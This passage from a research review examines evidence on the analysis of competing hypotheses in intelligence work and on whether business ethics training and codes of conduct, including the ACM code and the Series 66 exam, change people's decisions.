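The current version has eight steps, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out in full. In short, the analyst has to:

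1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, making sure that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the hypotheses.
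5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the lowest total is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the conclusion and say why the alternatives were rejected.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

In the third step, the analyst goes through the matrix row by row, comparing each item of evidence against all the hypotheses before moving to the next. This is supposed to stop analysts from building a case for the hypothesis they favor.

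### What the scoring rule leaves out

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a neighboring army is preparing an attack or holding an exercise. The analyst has five reports, one each on field hospitals, fuel depots, bridging equipment, canceled leave and the army's commander going on holiday. The analyst rates each report's consistency with each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). In the order listed, the ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for the attack, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for the exercise.

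Four of the five reports point strongly toward an attack, and almost nothing points toward an exercise. But ACH users add up only the negative ratings, so they rank the exercise (−1) above the attack (−2).

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, uses the supporting reports too. The analyst starts with how likely each hypothesis was beforehand, then asks how likely each report would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose an attack and an exercise were equally likely at first. Each of the first four reports has a probability of 0.8 if an attack is coming and 0.5 if it is an exercise. The holiday has a probability of 0.1 before an attack and 0.3 during an exercise. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of an attack are then

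(0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁴ × (0.1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 6.55 × 0.33 ≈ 2.2 to 1,

which is a probability of about 69%. The holiday would have to be more than six and a half times as likely during an exercise as before an attack to make the exercise the better bet, and here it is only three times as likely. ACH would give the right answer if the contrary evidence were that strong, but the rule has no way to tell.

Heuer's rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But most intelligence questions are about particular events, such as whether an army is about to attack, and finding that its commander is on holiday can't rule out an attack.

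The ratings also depend on judgment that the steps don't control. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against B. All three analysts give A a total of −5. The first rates each of B's three items −2, for a total of −6, so A wins. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which produces a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and gives B only −3, so B wins. Their results differ because nobody told them how strong evidence must be to earn a −2. An analyst who already wanted A to win could get that result by using −2 more freely, much as the hospital team could by adjusting its weights.

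The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) raises two further objections. ACH does not account for how plausible a hypothesis was to begin with, and analysts may miss that a piece of evidence fits several hypotheses. For example, a government might recall its diplomats because it intends to start a war or because it hopes to prevent one.

Overlapping evidence is also a problem. An army that sets up field hospitals probably moves fuel too, so four reports may provide less evidence than four independent ones would. The Bayesian calculation above assumes the reports are independent, although Bayes' rule can account for overlap. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. The hospital team's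 scores for beneficence and non-maleficence overlap in the same way.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In the most informative test of ACH, 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization worked on the same problem. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day ACH course beforehand and use the technique, while the other half took the course afterwards. The researchers published the analysts' written work and probability estimates in separate papers, but both papers describe the same sample.

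The analysts read about a man captured in the fictional region of Zuma, where four tribes live. Acanda make up 5% of the population, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45% (the base rates). The analysts also learned how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which traits the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of Conda but 10% of Acanda. He had taken a truth serum, which ruled out lying. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

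| Result | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | .26 | .21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | .68 | .17 |

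The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from ACH being 2 points better to 11 points worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ACH did harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely. The ACH group was also no better at ranking the hypotheses, which Heuer's supporters might say is the purpose of ACH, rather than estimating probabilities. Only one of its 25 members put all four tribes in the right order, and 20 had ties.

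The ties make sense given the scoring rule. If a trait counts against a tribe when fewer than half its members share it with the captive, Acanda, Bango and Conda each have five traits against them and Dengo has seven. An analyst who followed this version of the rule perfectly would tie the other three for first place and rank Dengo last, even though Dengo is the second most likely.

The result for base rates is more worrying. The eight steps don't include considering how common each tribe is, and only 12% of the ACH group did so, compared with 52% of the others. Someone who handled the 12 traits perfectly but ignored the population shares would put Acanda first at 36%, just ahead of Conda at 33%, although only one person in 20 is Acanda. Using the base rates wasn't enough by itself, since the group without ACH chose the right tribe no more often. Still, many in the ACH group would apparently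 have thought of the base rates without the method. An ethics committee working through a fixed list could likewise overlook something its members would otherwise have raised.

ACH users were much better at judging which evidence was useful. Their ratings correlated at .68 with how much each trait helps to identify the tribe, compared with .17 for people who didn't use ACH. This suggests that people learn something from comparing every hypothesis on each item. But ACH users who rated the evidence well weren't noticeably more accurate about the tribe (the correlation with error was −.10), while in the other group, people who rated it well did make smaller errors (−.42). The researchers hadn't expected this difference and wanted someone to repeat the test. The fifth step may explain it, by making analysts turn what they have learned into a few crude scores and discard half of it.

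The researchers also gave the comparison group some guidance. They told its members to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most useful evidence and say why they rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of them drew a matrix without being asked. The experiment therefore compared ACH with a short set of sensible instructions, and ACH might still beat no guidance at all.

### When the matrix and the conclusion disagree

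Most of the ACH group did not use ACH as Heuer designed it. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 counted evidence on both sides, which was arguably better than what they were taught. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of what happens when an agency teaches ACH, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone followed it.

Agencies change the method too. Dhami and colleagues note that, in one handbook, the British Ministry of Defence tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and then add up the scores. This counts supporting evidence and is closer to Bayes' rule, though Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods instead of adding them. Analysts who follow the handbook presumably believe they are using ACH.

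The final conclusion matched the analyst's own revised matrix in only 16 of the 25 cases. The other nine analysts reported a different conclusion from the one their matrix favored. They may have had good reasons, such as noticing that the matrix's result made no sense. But a supervisor who assumed that the matrix had produced the conclusion would have been wrong in more than a third of cases.

In the group without ACH, the researchers could check only 16 of the 25 conclusions, because the rest had no identifiable scoring behind them. All 16 matched the work that preceded them. ACH therefore produced more mismatches but also made every analyst's work checkable. A supervisor could have found the nine mismatches by comparing each matrix with its conclusion, and could then have asked about them, but the matrix is useful as an audit trail only if someone makes that comparison.

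### Correcting and averaging the answers

Only one of the four tribes can be correct, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. The ACH group's totals averaged 177%, and the other group's averaged 154%. People commonly give totals that are too high when they judge possibilities one at a time, because each seems fairly plausible by itself.

Someone else can later correct probabilities that don't add up to 100%, without asking the analyst to think differently. Suppose an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. The smallest adjustment that brings the total to 100% is to subtract 5 points from each, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Dividing each by 1.2 also works, and this method did slightly better in the experiment. Subtraction reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all of the difference in error between the ACH group and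 the others, so the extra error with ACH came mostly from inflated totals.

Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Averaging the answers of as few as three gave much of the benefit.

The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds. An analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have an error of 13.5 points, about 41% below the original figure and slightly better than the typical analyst after correction. Averaging random numbers also reduces the error a lot, because the averages settle near 25%. But the average of all 50 analysts was more accurate than answering 25% for every tribe, and larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random numbers. So the analysts did know something, and averaging brought it out. The main limitation is that the study used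 only one problem with one set of right answers.

Other evidence suggests that statistical methods are useful in intelligence work. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. Stastny and Lehner (2018) studied a classified prediction market in which US analysts could see the group's combined estimate and add their own. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts produced by conventional methods on the same questions.

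These corrections leave less room for rationalization than a matrix does. If an agency decides in advance to average three analysts' probabilities, no analyst can adjust the weights to get the answer they want. An ethics committee could do the same with its predictions, such as the chance that an elderly patient will fall again at home. It could also average its members' opinions on how much her freedom matters, but that would only be a compromise, since there is no known answer for the average to approach.

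### Does ACH stop people from defending a first conclusion?

The tribe experiment had a known answer, but it wasn't a good test of ACH's original purpose. The analysts had no reason to favor one tribe, and the researchers gave them all four hypotheses. To test for confirmation bias, researchers usually have to give people a favorite hypothesis first.

Lehner and colleagues (2008) did this by presenting evidence that pointed to one hypothesis early on and another later. They measured whether people who were confident in the early favorite tended to read later evidence as supporting it. ACH reduced this bias in people without experience in intelligence analysis but not in those with experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. ACH didn't seem to make anyone more willing to switch to another hypothesis. The study had only 24 participants in four groups, and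 some of those in the comparison groups already knew ACH, so both the favorable and unfavorable results are weak evidence.

Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received evidence about an intelligence scenario. Schwitzgebel and Cushman similarly found that instructing philosophers to reflect did not make them less sensitive to the order of cases.

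Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH with 191 law students, who read about a suspect who seemed guilty and then chose what further evidence to collect. Students with and without ACH mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias to correct. Both groups ended up with similar views about his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, so the study was also a weak test of ACH.

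In Karvetski and Mandel's experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was uncertain, which made the task closer to real intelligence work. Participants saw a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants, with official ratings of the informants' reliability and information. They had already said what probability each of these labels meant to them. There was no right answer, but the researchers could check whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another.

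The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs. If the evidence in one case suggested a gang member, identical evidence in its twin suggested a street artist, so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities. ACH users' answers were off by an average of 22 points, compared with 18 for people who didn't use it (p = .051). The difference is small and could be chance, but there was no sign that ACH made people more consistent, as a step-by-step method ought to.

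ACH users also treated uninformative evidence as support. An informant's claim that a participant judged 50% likely to be true should not have favored any hypothesis. On average, such a claim still shifted the matrix toward the hypothesis the informant had mentioned, by about a third as much as a claim the participant was certain of. In both groups, participants' judgments moved much less far from 50% than their own numbers implied they should.

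Even the layout of the matrix may matter. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff a problem in which people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who considered contrary evidence would choose the other. With ACH's layout, 62% chose the answer that suggests confirmation bias, about the same as the 67% of those who read the evidence as ordinary text. When the table had hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns instead, only 39% did. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read across a row, taking in all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next. The layout would be easy to change, but participants didn't go through the rest of ACH, so the results don't apply to its other seven steps.

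The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Judging by their choices, 66% weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19% looked only at supporting evidence and 15% only at contrary evidence. Most analysts may not have the bias Heuer was trying to cure, but this study isn't enough to conclude that, because its participants hadn't spent two years telling ministers that one of the hypotheses was true.

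In a 2024 review of six experiments on ACH, including most of those above, two reviewers concluded that the technique as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment and may harm it, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to require it. One of them had worked on several of the experiments, so the review isn't independent, but its conclusion fits the results, none of which shows a clear gain in accuracy.

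Simpler remedies for confirmation bias have a better record. In a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people discounted contrary evidence less if they first imagined how they would have reacted had the same evidence pointed the other way. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that one session of a video game that diagnosed players' biases and gave them feedback reduced those biases for at least two months. Training in probability can also help. When Mandel (2015) asked analysts to judge two competing hypotheses and then choose between them, only 53% consistently chose the one they had called more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. So structure itself doesn't seem to be the problem with ACH. An ethics committee could easily use the first remedy by asking whether it would accept the same argument if it favored the other treatment.

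### The case for structured techniques

Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of structured techniques found ACH effective and described the evidence for it as highly credible. The studies available then were small and had mixed results, and most of the experiments described here came later, so the review should now be cited alongside those later results.

Defenders also point out that accuracy isn't the only goal. Artner, Girven and Bruce list other benefits in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 pilot study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The techniques can help analysts work together and see where they disagree, and they let readers follow the reasoning and challenge it. Artner and his colleagues also read 63 intelligence reports, most of which didn't visibly use any of the techniques. Those that did, often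 by setting out several scenarios, covered a wider range of outcomes and usually separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. In the others, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue.

This helps an official who has to prepare for more than one future. But a report built around alternative scenarios is bound to contain alternatives, and the reviewers could see which reports had used a technique. They didn't examine accuracy or describe any of the reports as using ACH. They presented their findings as a pilot for a larger study.

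Artner and colleagues also report mixed results from earlier research. A 2000 study by the Joint Military Intelligence College found that structured hypothesis testing greatly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's opinion, sometimes left people more confident in what they already believed. They may feel that answering someone who was only playing a part was enough to test their view.

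Many practitioners think the techniques are most useful for generating insight, such as an explanation nobody had considered, and doubt that they can replace expertise. The tribe experiment couldn't have detected this benefit because it supplied the hypotheses. The little evidence that exists isn't encouraging. In small studies with 27 junior engineers, Kretz and colleagues found that people using ACH didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using other techniques. The claim that ACH helps groups is also largely untested. Convertino and colleagues studied nine three-person student teams using a shared version of ACH and found more confirmation bias in teams whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every team used ACH, the study couldn't show whether it helped.

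Analysts are divided over the techniques. Many told Artner and colleagues that they take too long, though advocates reply that they save time later in editing. In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, about one in three said they never used the techniques.

How agencies teach the techniques may also matter. According to Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, Americans treat them as separate tools, while Europeans teach them as part of a broader method drawn from social science. They argue that research has overlooked these differences and so gives a distorted picture of how well the techniques work, and that analysts do better when they use the techniques together, creatively and with critical thinking. Their criticism is fair when applied to experiments in which people work alone after a half-day course. But they base their case on the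 teaching of Norwegian specialists, feedback from Ukrainian officers and research within British intelligence. People can sincerely praise a course that hasn't made them more accurate, as the hospital satisfaction surveys suggest.

A newer RAND proposal might help settle the argument. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want analysts to supplement existing structured techniques with forecasting methods, which means asking precise questions about the future and answering them with probabilities. For example, an analyst might use scenarios to work out what could happen and then estimate how likely each outcome is.

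If agencies did this routinely, they would collect thousands of predictions that could eventually be checked against events. They could then randomly assign some teams to use ACH before forecasting and others to spend the same time in free discussion. Using real problems, experienced analysts and group work would address the defenders' main complaints about the laboratory experiments. The trial would also show whether teams using ACH abandon a mistaken forecast sooner as contrary evidence comes in, which is what Heuer designed it to help them do.

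## Ethics training and codes of conduct in business

Employers and regulators have records of complaints, dismissals and convictions, which show some of what people did after their ethics training. Researchers have seldom used these records. They have usually given trainees a questionnaire instead, which is cheaper but much less informative.

### One bribe, three kinds of teaching

Naidoo (2020), in *Max. Classroom Capacity*, repeats a teaching case that Brenner and Molander published in 1977. A minister asks a manager for a $200,000 consulting fee in a country where such payments are common. In return, he will help her company win a $100 million contract with a profit of at least $5 million. If she refuses, a foreign competitor will probably get the contract.

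Many companies have a code of conduct. If the code bans bribes, a manager deciding whether to pay a fee to win a contract has her answer as soon as she admits that the fee is a bribe. If she wants the contract, she will argue about what to call the fee. Andrew Fastow was the finance chief of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. He has said that he tried to follow the rules technically while using loopholes to undermine their purpose.

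Business schools also teach ethical theories. Dinkel and Lingwall (2026), in *Legality and the Ethical Frameworks of U.S. Workers*, took four from a range of textbooks. Utilitarianism means judging an action by its consequences for everyone. Universalizability, an idea from Immanuel Kant, is a test of whether an action would still achieve its aim if everybody did it. The bribe fails that test because nobody would gain an advantage if every bidder paid the minister. Virtue ethics means considering what an honest person or company would do. Ethical egoism is the view that people should follow their own interests, which for a company means maximizing profit.

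The egoist's answer depends on a guess about the chance of getting caught. If a prosecution would cost the company $50 million, the bribe loses money on average once that chance exceeds about 10%. A manager who wants the contract can estimate it at 5% and so justify the bribe. A utilitarian has to guess at even more, including how the competitor's workers would fare and whether the minister's country would end up with a worse supplier.

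The psychologist Michael Mumford and his colleagues teach a set of strategies instead of a theory. Their method, sensemaking training, assumes that people need to work out what is going on before they can judge it. Suppose a minister asks a manager for money in exchange for a contract. The manager first considers the causes of the problem, such as whether the minister asks every bidder for money or whether her bid is too weak to win without help. She then forecasts the consequences, such as a second request next year, or a junior colleague learning that this is how the company gets contracts. Next she checks her own biases. Her bonus may depend on this sale, and she can ask whether she would accept "that's how business works here" as an excuse from a competitor. She also consults someone else, such as the company's lawyer, before she chooses.

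A determined rationalizer could go through all of this, predict that nobody will find out, and still pay. But the strategies give her more help than a list of values does. The lawyer may tell her something she didn't know, and the question about the competitor resembles the exercise that reduced bias in Lord, Lepper and Preston's study, where people imagined the same evidence supporting the opposite conclusion.

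### Which considerations persuade workers?

Ethical theories won't change many decisions at work if workers find them unconvincing. Dinkel and Lingwall tested their appeal in 2025 on 988 US workers. They showed each person up to ten pairs of decisions that a company might make and asked which was more ethical. Every decision came with five facts, and the researchers randomly made each fact good, bad or unclear. This let them estimate how much each fact changed the chance that people would choose a decision.

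| Fact about the decision | Good instead of unclear | Bad instead of unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is legal | +12 points | −17 points |
| Its effect on the world | +11 | −11 |
| The effect if every company did it | +10 | −9 |
| Its fit with company values such as fairness | +9 | −11 |
| Its effect on the company's profits | +4 | −8 |

Legality mattered most, but the other four facts together could outweigh it. If the effects simply add up, an illegal decision that is good in the other four respects comes out 17 points above a decision where all five facts are unclear, and a legal decision that is bad in those four respects comes out 27 points below that baseline.

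People's stated views only partly matched their later choices. Legality ranked highest and profit lowest both times. But 91% had agreed beforehand that values are important to consider in an ethical dilemma at work, while 73% had said the same of what would happen if all companies acted the same way. In the experiment, the facts about these two considerations had about the same influence. The wording may explain the mismatch. The fact about all companies acting the same way was meant to represent Kant's test, but it described good or bad results for the world, so people who cared only about consequences also had reason to respond to it.

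The experiment also left out the hardest part of using a framework. Participants read that a decision would make the world much better off, but the manager with the bribe has to work that out herself and can fool herself in doing so. The results therefore show that people find each framework's conclusions persuasive, but not that reasoning with one would change their decisions. The results also suggest that a manager who picks her framework after making up her mind will have several to choose from that her colleagues would accept.

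### What training changes

Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, pooled evaluations of 25 business ethics programs. They concluded that the programs did very little to improve ethical perceptions, awareness or behavior.

Reviews like this usually report results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, 58% of trained people score above the average untrained person when *d* is 0.2, 69% when it is 0.5 and 79% when it is 0.8. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

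The overall effect was small, but it varied widely by outcome. In Naidoo's summary of the meta-analysis, training had a medium to large effect on moral reasoning, a small effect on awareness of ethical issues and no beneficial effect on behavior. Only two studies had measured behavior, so the last finding mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

The gain in reasoning does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Researchers often measure moral reasoning with the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed to place people's judgments at different stages of moral development. The test scores which considerations people rate as important in a dilemma, so a student can improve without deciding any dilemma differently. Results on the test also vary. Ethics Unwrapped's *Can Ethics Be Taught?* cites a review by Rest and Thoma in which 25 of 55 studies found a significant improvement.

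The rules are probably the easiest thing to teach, but people can know them well and still behave badly. Fastow must have known Enron's rules well to find the loopholes.

Waples and his colleagues found larger effects when ethics programs taught skills for a particular job, focused on reasoning, and were run as professional workshops instead of university courses. Training done for compliance had the weakest results. A 2017 meta-analysis that covered both company training and business schools also found that focused workshops for professionals worked better. A 2016 review of teaching methods put the effect of general discussion at 0.31 and of teaching people to follow norms at 0.37, both well below the best methods.

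These comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial because programs differ in many ways at once. A workshop may look better because its students already work in the field and can see why the training matters. Mumford, who designs reasoning-based ethics training, co-wrote both meta-analyses. This makes the poor overall result in 2009 more believable, since it went against his interest, but the advantage for reasoning-based teaching should be treated with more caution.

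The other evidence on conduct is mixed. Naidoo cites a 2011 assessment by Warner and colleagues, which found that battlefield ethics training reduced unethical behavior among US soldiers. Warren and colleagues (2014) found that training at work improved a company's ethical culture, though the benefit faded after two years. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* found no significant link between past ethics training and misconduct among researchers at an Ethiopian university, and it describes earlier studies of research ethics training as conflicting. A survey like this can't show that training is useless, because a department may send people to training because it already has a misconduct problem.

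Even studies that measure behavior can have little to do with working life. In one of the two laboratory studies of student honesty that Schwitzgebel found, Bloodgood and colleagues had 230 business students do timed word-search puzzles. Someone who wouldn't cheat on a puzzle might still bribe a government minister.

### How a course can inflate its own results

*How Do We Know What Works?* (Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, 2016) reviewed how researchers had evaluated 380 ethics trainings in 243 studies. It notes that training programs appear to have a positive effect on average, but that the effect varies considerably. Some of that variation may come from the measures researchers used, since the 2017 meta-analysis found considerable problems with many of them.

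Suppose trainers give employees a 20-question test before and after a course. The average score rises from 12 to 15, and the standard deviation is 4, so *d* is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which is close to a large effect. But people often do better the second time they take a test, and trainers who test only their own students can't tell how much of the rise comes from this. If colleagues who took the test twice without the course improved from 12 to 13.5, the course accounts for only half of the rise, and its *d* is about 0.38.

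Some researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's gains instead of their scores, which can exaggerate the effect further. If the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the gains have a standard deviation of 4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 2.5. The same three-point rise then gives a *d* of about 1.2.

Trainers who also write the test may, without any dishonesty, fill it with their own vocabulary. Anyone who has memorized the course's list of strategies can answer a question such as "Which strategy should the manager use first?", but a colleague who skipped the course could get it wrong even if they would refuse a bribe without hesitation. People who disliked the course may also skip the final test, leaving the more enthusiastic ones to take it.

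### A course for future software developers

In *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid prompting students with the right answer. They studied a semester-long university course in technology ethics in which students learned several ethical theories and role-played software development decisions. Afterwards, 67 students from the course and 315 other students imagined developing products such as facial recognition software. Only half the scenarios mentioned an ethical concern.

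The ethics students scored 5.8 on a seven-point scale for seeing the scenarios as moral issues, compared with 5.2 for the others. They said they would rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, and give more weight to society's goals. They also found the consequences of their decisions harder to predict. The researchers had expected the gap in moral awareness to depend on whether the scenario mentioned the ethical problem, but this made no noticeable difference. The study therefore gives little evidence that the course had made students especially good at spotting problems nobody had pointed out.

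The students had chosen the course, and only about half of the class took part in the study. The researchers had planned to compare students before and after the course, but only 33 of the ethics students completed both surveys. Among students who took the earlier survey, the two groups looked much alike at the start, which is mildly reassuring. Foster-Hanson and colleagues draw no conclusion about causes.

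They ask whether a course could make students deliberate more without changing their judgments. Their results can't answer that, because the students were asked how they would decide and what they would consider, but not what they would do. An earlier study by Oktar and colleagues comes closer to an answer. Students in an ethics course changed their minds about issues such as abortion and eating meat, and the change was related to relying less on intuition, but greater reliance on deliberation didn't predict it.

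### Developers who read the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision-making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make a decision in each of 11 short workplace dilemmas. Most of the dilemmas were based on questions that programmers had posted online. The researchers preferred ones that had divided people in a pilot, because easy cases don't require a code.

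All participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and showed them a short version, with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, modeled on Volkswagen's emissions scandal, participants could agree to build software that detects a test and cheats on it. The reported counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would build it (43%), compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%). Nearly all the professionals had said that ethical behavior was important for success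 in an organization.

With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. In a dilemma that split people evenly, it had a good chance of detecting a difference among professionals only if the difference was about 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for the 11 dilemmas tested would raise that threshold. The resuscitation checklist in the Swiss hospitals changed the decisions of about 13 patients in every 100, an effect this study would probably have missed. The biggest gap among the professionals was in a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. One gap that large could easily arise by chance across so many comparisons, although it would look significant on its own.

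The design has other limits. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the study tests what a specific code adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether students had looked at the background page, but not whether professionals had. They also didn't mark either option as right, so a difference between the groups' answers would have shown that the code changed verdicts, but not whether it improved them.

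When asked afterwards whether they had recognized any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This comparison appears to have been unplanned. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers about notorious cases like this one. That might work, but students who follow such stories may already care more about ethics, and someone who had just agreed to cheat might not want to mention Volkswagen.

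### Codes with consequences

Participants in the ACM study faced no risk of being caught, whereas most codes in real companies come with at least some threat of discipline. That may be why the code had so little effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that did find fewer unethical decisions with a code, and two that found no significant effect.

In a survey experiment by Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), which Dinkel and Lingwall describe, the threat of formal sanctions had only an indirect effect on how likely managers said they were to break the law. It influenced them through their moral view of the act and the consequences they expected from being associated with it. Obedience to authority had a direct effect, which suggests that a code may be less effective in a company whose bosses ignore it.

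Visibility may also matter. Ethical Systems' *Teaching Ethics* describes a study in which researchers concluded that ethics education can change behavior without changing people's values. Ethical Systems' own explanation is that people follow good norms when the norms are clear and others can see what they do. If that is right, a company might get more out of its anti-bribery code by publishing each team's payments to consultants than by making everyone reread the code.

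According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software. They complained to management but never went to the authorities. A code that helped them recognize the problem would have been of little use, because they had already recognized it and needed somebody with the power to stop the project.

These studies are only indirect evidence about enforcement. A company with many branches could test it directly by giving them all the same code, regularly auditing a random half, and comparing customer complaints as well as the violations that auditors find. Counting only the violations would make the audited branches look worse simply because someone was checking.

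### An exam that lost some of its ethics

The best evidence on conduct comes from US financial advisers, who must pass qualifying exams, including the Series 66, before they can sell investment advice. Until 2010, rules and ethics made up 80% of the Series 66, and technical subjects such as the theory of capital markets made up the rest. The split then changed to 50–50. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared the later conduct of advisers who had passed the two versions.

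Researchers used records on nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017. The records include customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals, and civil and criminal cases, according to Ethics Unwrapped. *Study Finds Ethics Can Be Taught*, a Word&Way article by one of the researchers, reports that advisers who had passed an older exam with more ethics content were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year than those who had passed the newer exam. For example, if 4 in every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam broke the rules each year, about 3 in 1,000 of those with the older one would.

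The comparison is better than most because advisers didn't choose how much ethics to study. Someone who signs up for an ethics course may already be more honest than someone who doesn't, but these advisers had to take whichever version was in use. The change also followed calls for more technical training, so there is no obvious reason for less honest people to have started applying in 2010. Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year, so neither a corrupt branch nor a stock market crash can easily explain the difference between them.

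Advisers who passed the older exam had qualified earlier, which leaves some doubt about the result. The researchers compared people with similar industry experience, which is possible because people take the exam at different points in their careers. But in any given year, advisers who passed the older exam had still held the qualification longer, and may have learned from early mistakes or found better clients. The researchers report that differences in who chose to qualify don't fully explain the result.

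Kowaleski and colleagues tested whether the older exam had reduced only accidental violations, by teaching people more rules. They looked separately at theft, fraud and deceit, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam. Ethics Unwrapped reports 18,754 such incidents. Advisers who took the older exam committed fewer of these offenses too, and the researchers infer that the exam changed what advisers saw as acceptable.

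That is plausible, but fear could produce the same pattern. Someone who spends weeks studying securities law also learns that regulators investigate people and take away their licenses, and may decide that theft is too risky without coming to see it as more wrong. Customers are better off either way, so this is still an improvement in conduct, and it was measured outside the exam by what advisers did rather than how often they mentioned ethics.

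The result conflicts less with the ACM study than it first appears. If the code had deterred a quarter of the professionals who would otherwise have built the cheating software, the share would have fallen from 38% to about 28%, and a sample of 105 people is far too small to detect that drop reliably. The advisers had also studied for an exam that affected their careers, and a regulator enforced their rules, whereas the developers had skimmed a code for a survey.

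Strictly speaking, however, the exam isn't a structured ethical framework. Advisers studied the material once, often years before they faced a temptation, and nobody made them work through any steps when they faced it. Roddel's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a university news release, describes the researchers' idea that early exposure to ethics prepares people to behave well later. That idea supports teaching ethics early, but it gives little reason to think a checklist would or wouldn't help an adviser who is already thinking about a particular client's money.

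The timing of ethics training seems to matter. Advisers with a clean record responded most to the extra ethics content. Those with several years in the industry or past misconduct responded little or not at all. MIT Sloan reports that the exam often had no effect on people at firms where misconduct was common. A company that gives its annual ethics course to everyone may therefore spend much of the money on people whose habits the course won't change.

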